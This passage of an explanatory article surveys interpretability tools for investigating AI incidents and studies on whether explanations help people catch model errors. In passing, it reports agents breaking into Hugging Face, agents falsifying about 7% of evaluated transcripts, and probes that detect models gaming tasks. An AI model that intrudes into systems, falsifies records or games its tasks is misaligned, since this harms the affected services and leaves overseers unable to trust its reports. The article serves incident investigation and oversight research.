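In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced another tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the concepts that a model is close to putting into words, including some that never appear in its output, by calculating how changes in a middle layer would affect what the model goes on to write. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. If "company policy" appeared in the list just before the email agent wrote out the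 account details, investigators would have a reason to test whether the model had mistaken the old document for current policy.

Other tools detect a problem without explaining it. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one pattern in a model's internal numbers. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that probes can detect a model gaming a task while it is doing so. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in open-weight models detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe could stop the email agent in time to prevent a leak, but it shows only that a pattern is present, so the company would still have to find the cause.

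The leading teams have also changed their goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its root causes. One reason for the change is that models' text is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's update.

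This is progress for anyone investigating incidents, since Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what drove a model's decision. It also means that the people best placed to fully explain why a model wrote a particular sentence no longer have that as their main goal.

### Whether a deployer can use these tools

Even providers don't always look inside the model after an incident. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and their message board. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability". METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so evidence from inside the model would have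 been valuable. But nobody could run the main model again, because it was a research model that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

Keeping the internal numbers from the original run would avoid that problem but require much more storage. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, each token takes up about 1.3 MB. The email agent's second call alone would fill about 12 GB. Keeping the text and the model's files, then recomputing the numbers when someone needs them, takes far less space.

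A deployer that rents a closed model can do neither, because it receives only text. Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* criticized AI companies in September 2026 for still offering no feed of their models' internal states. Mitiga sells security monitoring and would like to use such a feed. A deployer that runs an open-weight model is better placed, because researchers have released code and trained versions of several of these tools for open models, and one has an online demonstration. Using them to diagnose a leak would still be a research project, with specialists to choose the tests and check the results, so no deployer can yet treat internal tracing as a routine part of its log.

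### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even if the lender gave its loan officers a good explanation with every score, they might not notice more of the model's mistakes. Experiments often find that explanations don't help people do this.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Every model gave the same predictions. Participants saw a model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its formula or only the inputs and the prediction.

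People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's price for a new apartment, so they understood it, but they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants did. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake, such as overpricing a strange apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information distracted participants. When the screen drew attention to the odd apartment, the disadvantage largely disappeared. A loan officer might therefore benefit more from a warning that an application is unusual than from a list of weights.

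The study tested members of the public on an unfamiliar task, but a trial with 457 American clinicians suggests that experts can struggle too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked the clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI advice, they were right 73% of the time. The table shows how an AI model's advice changed their accuracy, with and without images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction.

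| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

For example, the biased model might predict pneumonia mainly because a patient was old, and its highlights would then fall on parts of the image unrelated to pneumonia. Clinicians could see this evidence of a fault, but the explanations still recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

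*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, where 1 means two averages are one standard deviation apart. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

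The people's own ability mattered much more. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, the lender should worry less about how it presents explanations and more about whether its officers can judge loans without the model.

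Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find and read studies, and covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, working with AI improved on working alone by more when the AI provided explanations (*p* = 0.002).

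That is encouraging, but the comparison is between different experiments, so something else about those with explanations may have caused the difference. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the findings exploratory. A higher score also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

### How trust can rise while errors get through

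An explanation can improve results simply by making people follow a good model more often. In an invented example, the loan model recommends a decision on 100 applications and is correct on 80 of them. An officer either follows each recommendation or does the opposite.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
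| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 | 5 |
| Correct decisions in total | 70 | 77 |

The officer makes more correct decisions with explanations, so they would look like a success in a trial that measured only this. But she still makes fewer than the 80 the model would make alone, and she catches half as many of the model's errors as she did without explanations. If the lender employs her to catch errors, the explanations have made her less useful.

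Experiments have found the same tendency. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is partly because most explanations give reasons to accept the recommendation. "Two late payments" sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan even if the payments belong to another customer with the same name. The attribution would correctly describe the model's calculation but make the wrong refusal look better justified.

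Explanations work better when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than finding the way out, explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

For the loan officer, this might mean a link from "two late payments" to the account where they occurred, so that she can see whose account it is. The employee who approves the email agent's drafts might see a note beside the account number that identifies the customer record it came from. To provide that note, the company only needs to keep track of the data, not understand the model. It can test the note by occasionally putting the wrong customer's details into a practice draft and comparing how often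 employees stop the draft with and without the note.
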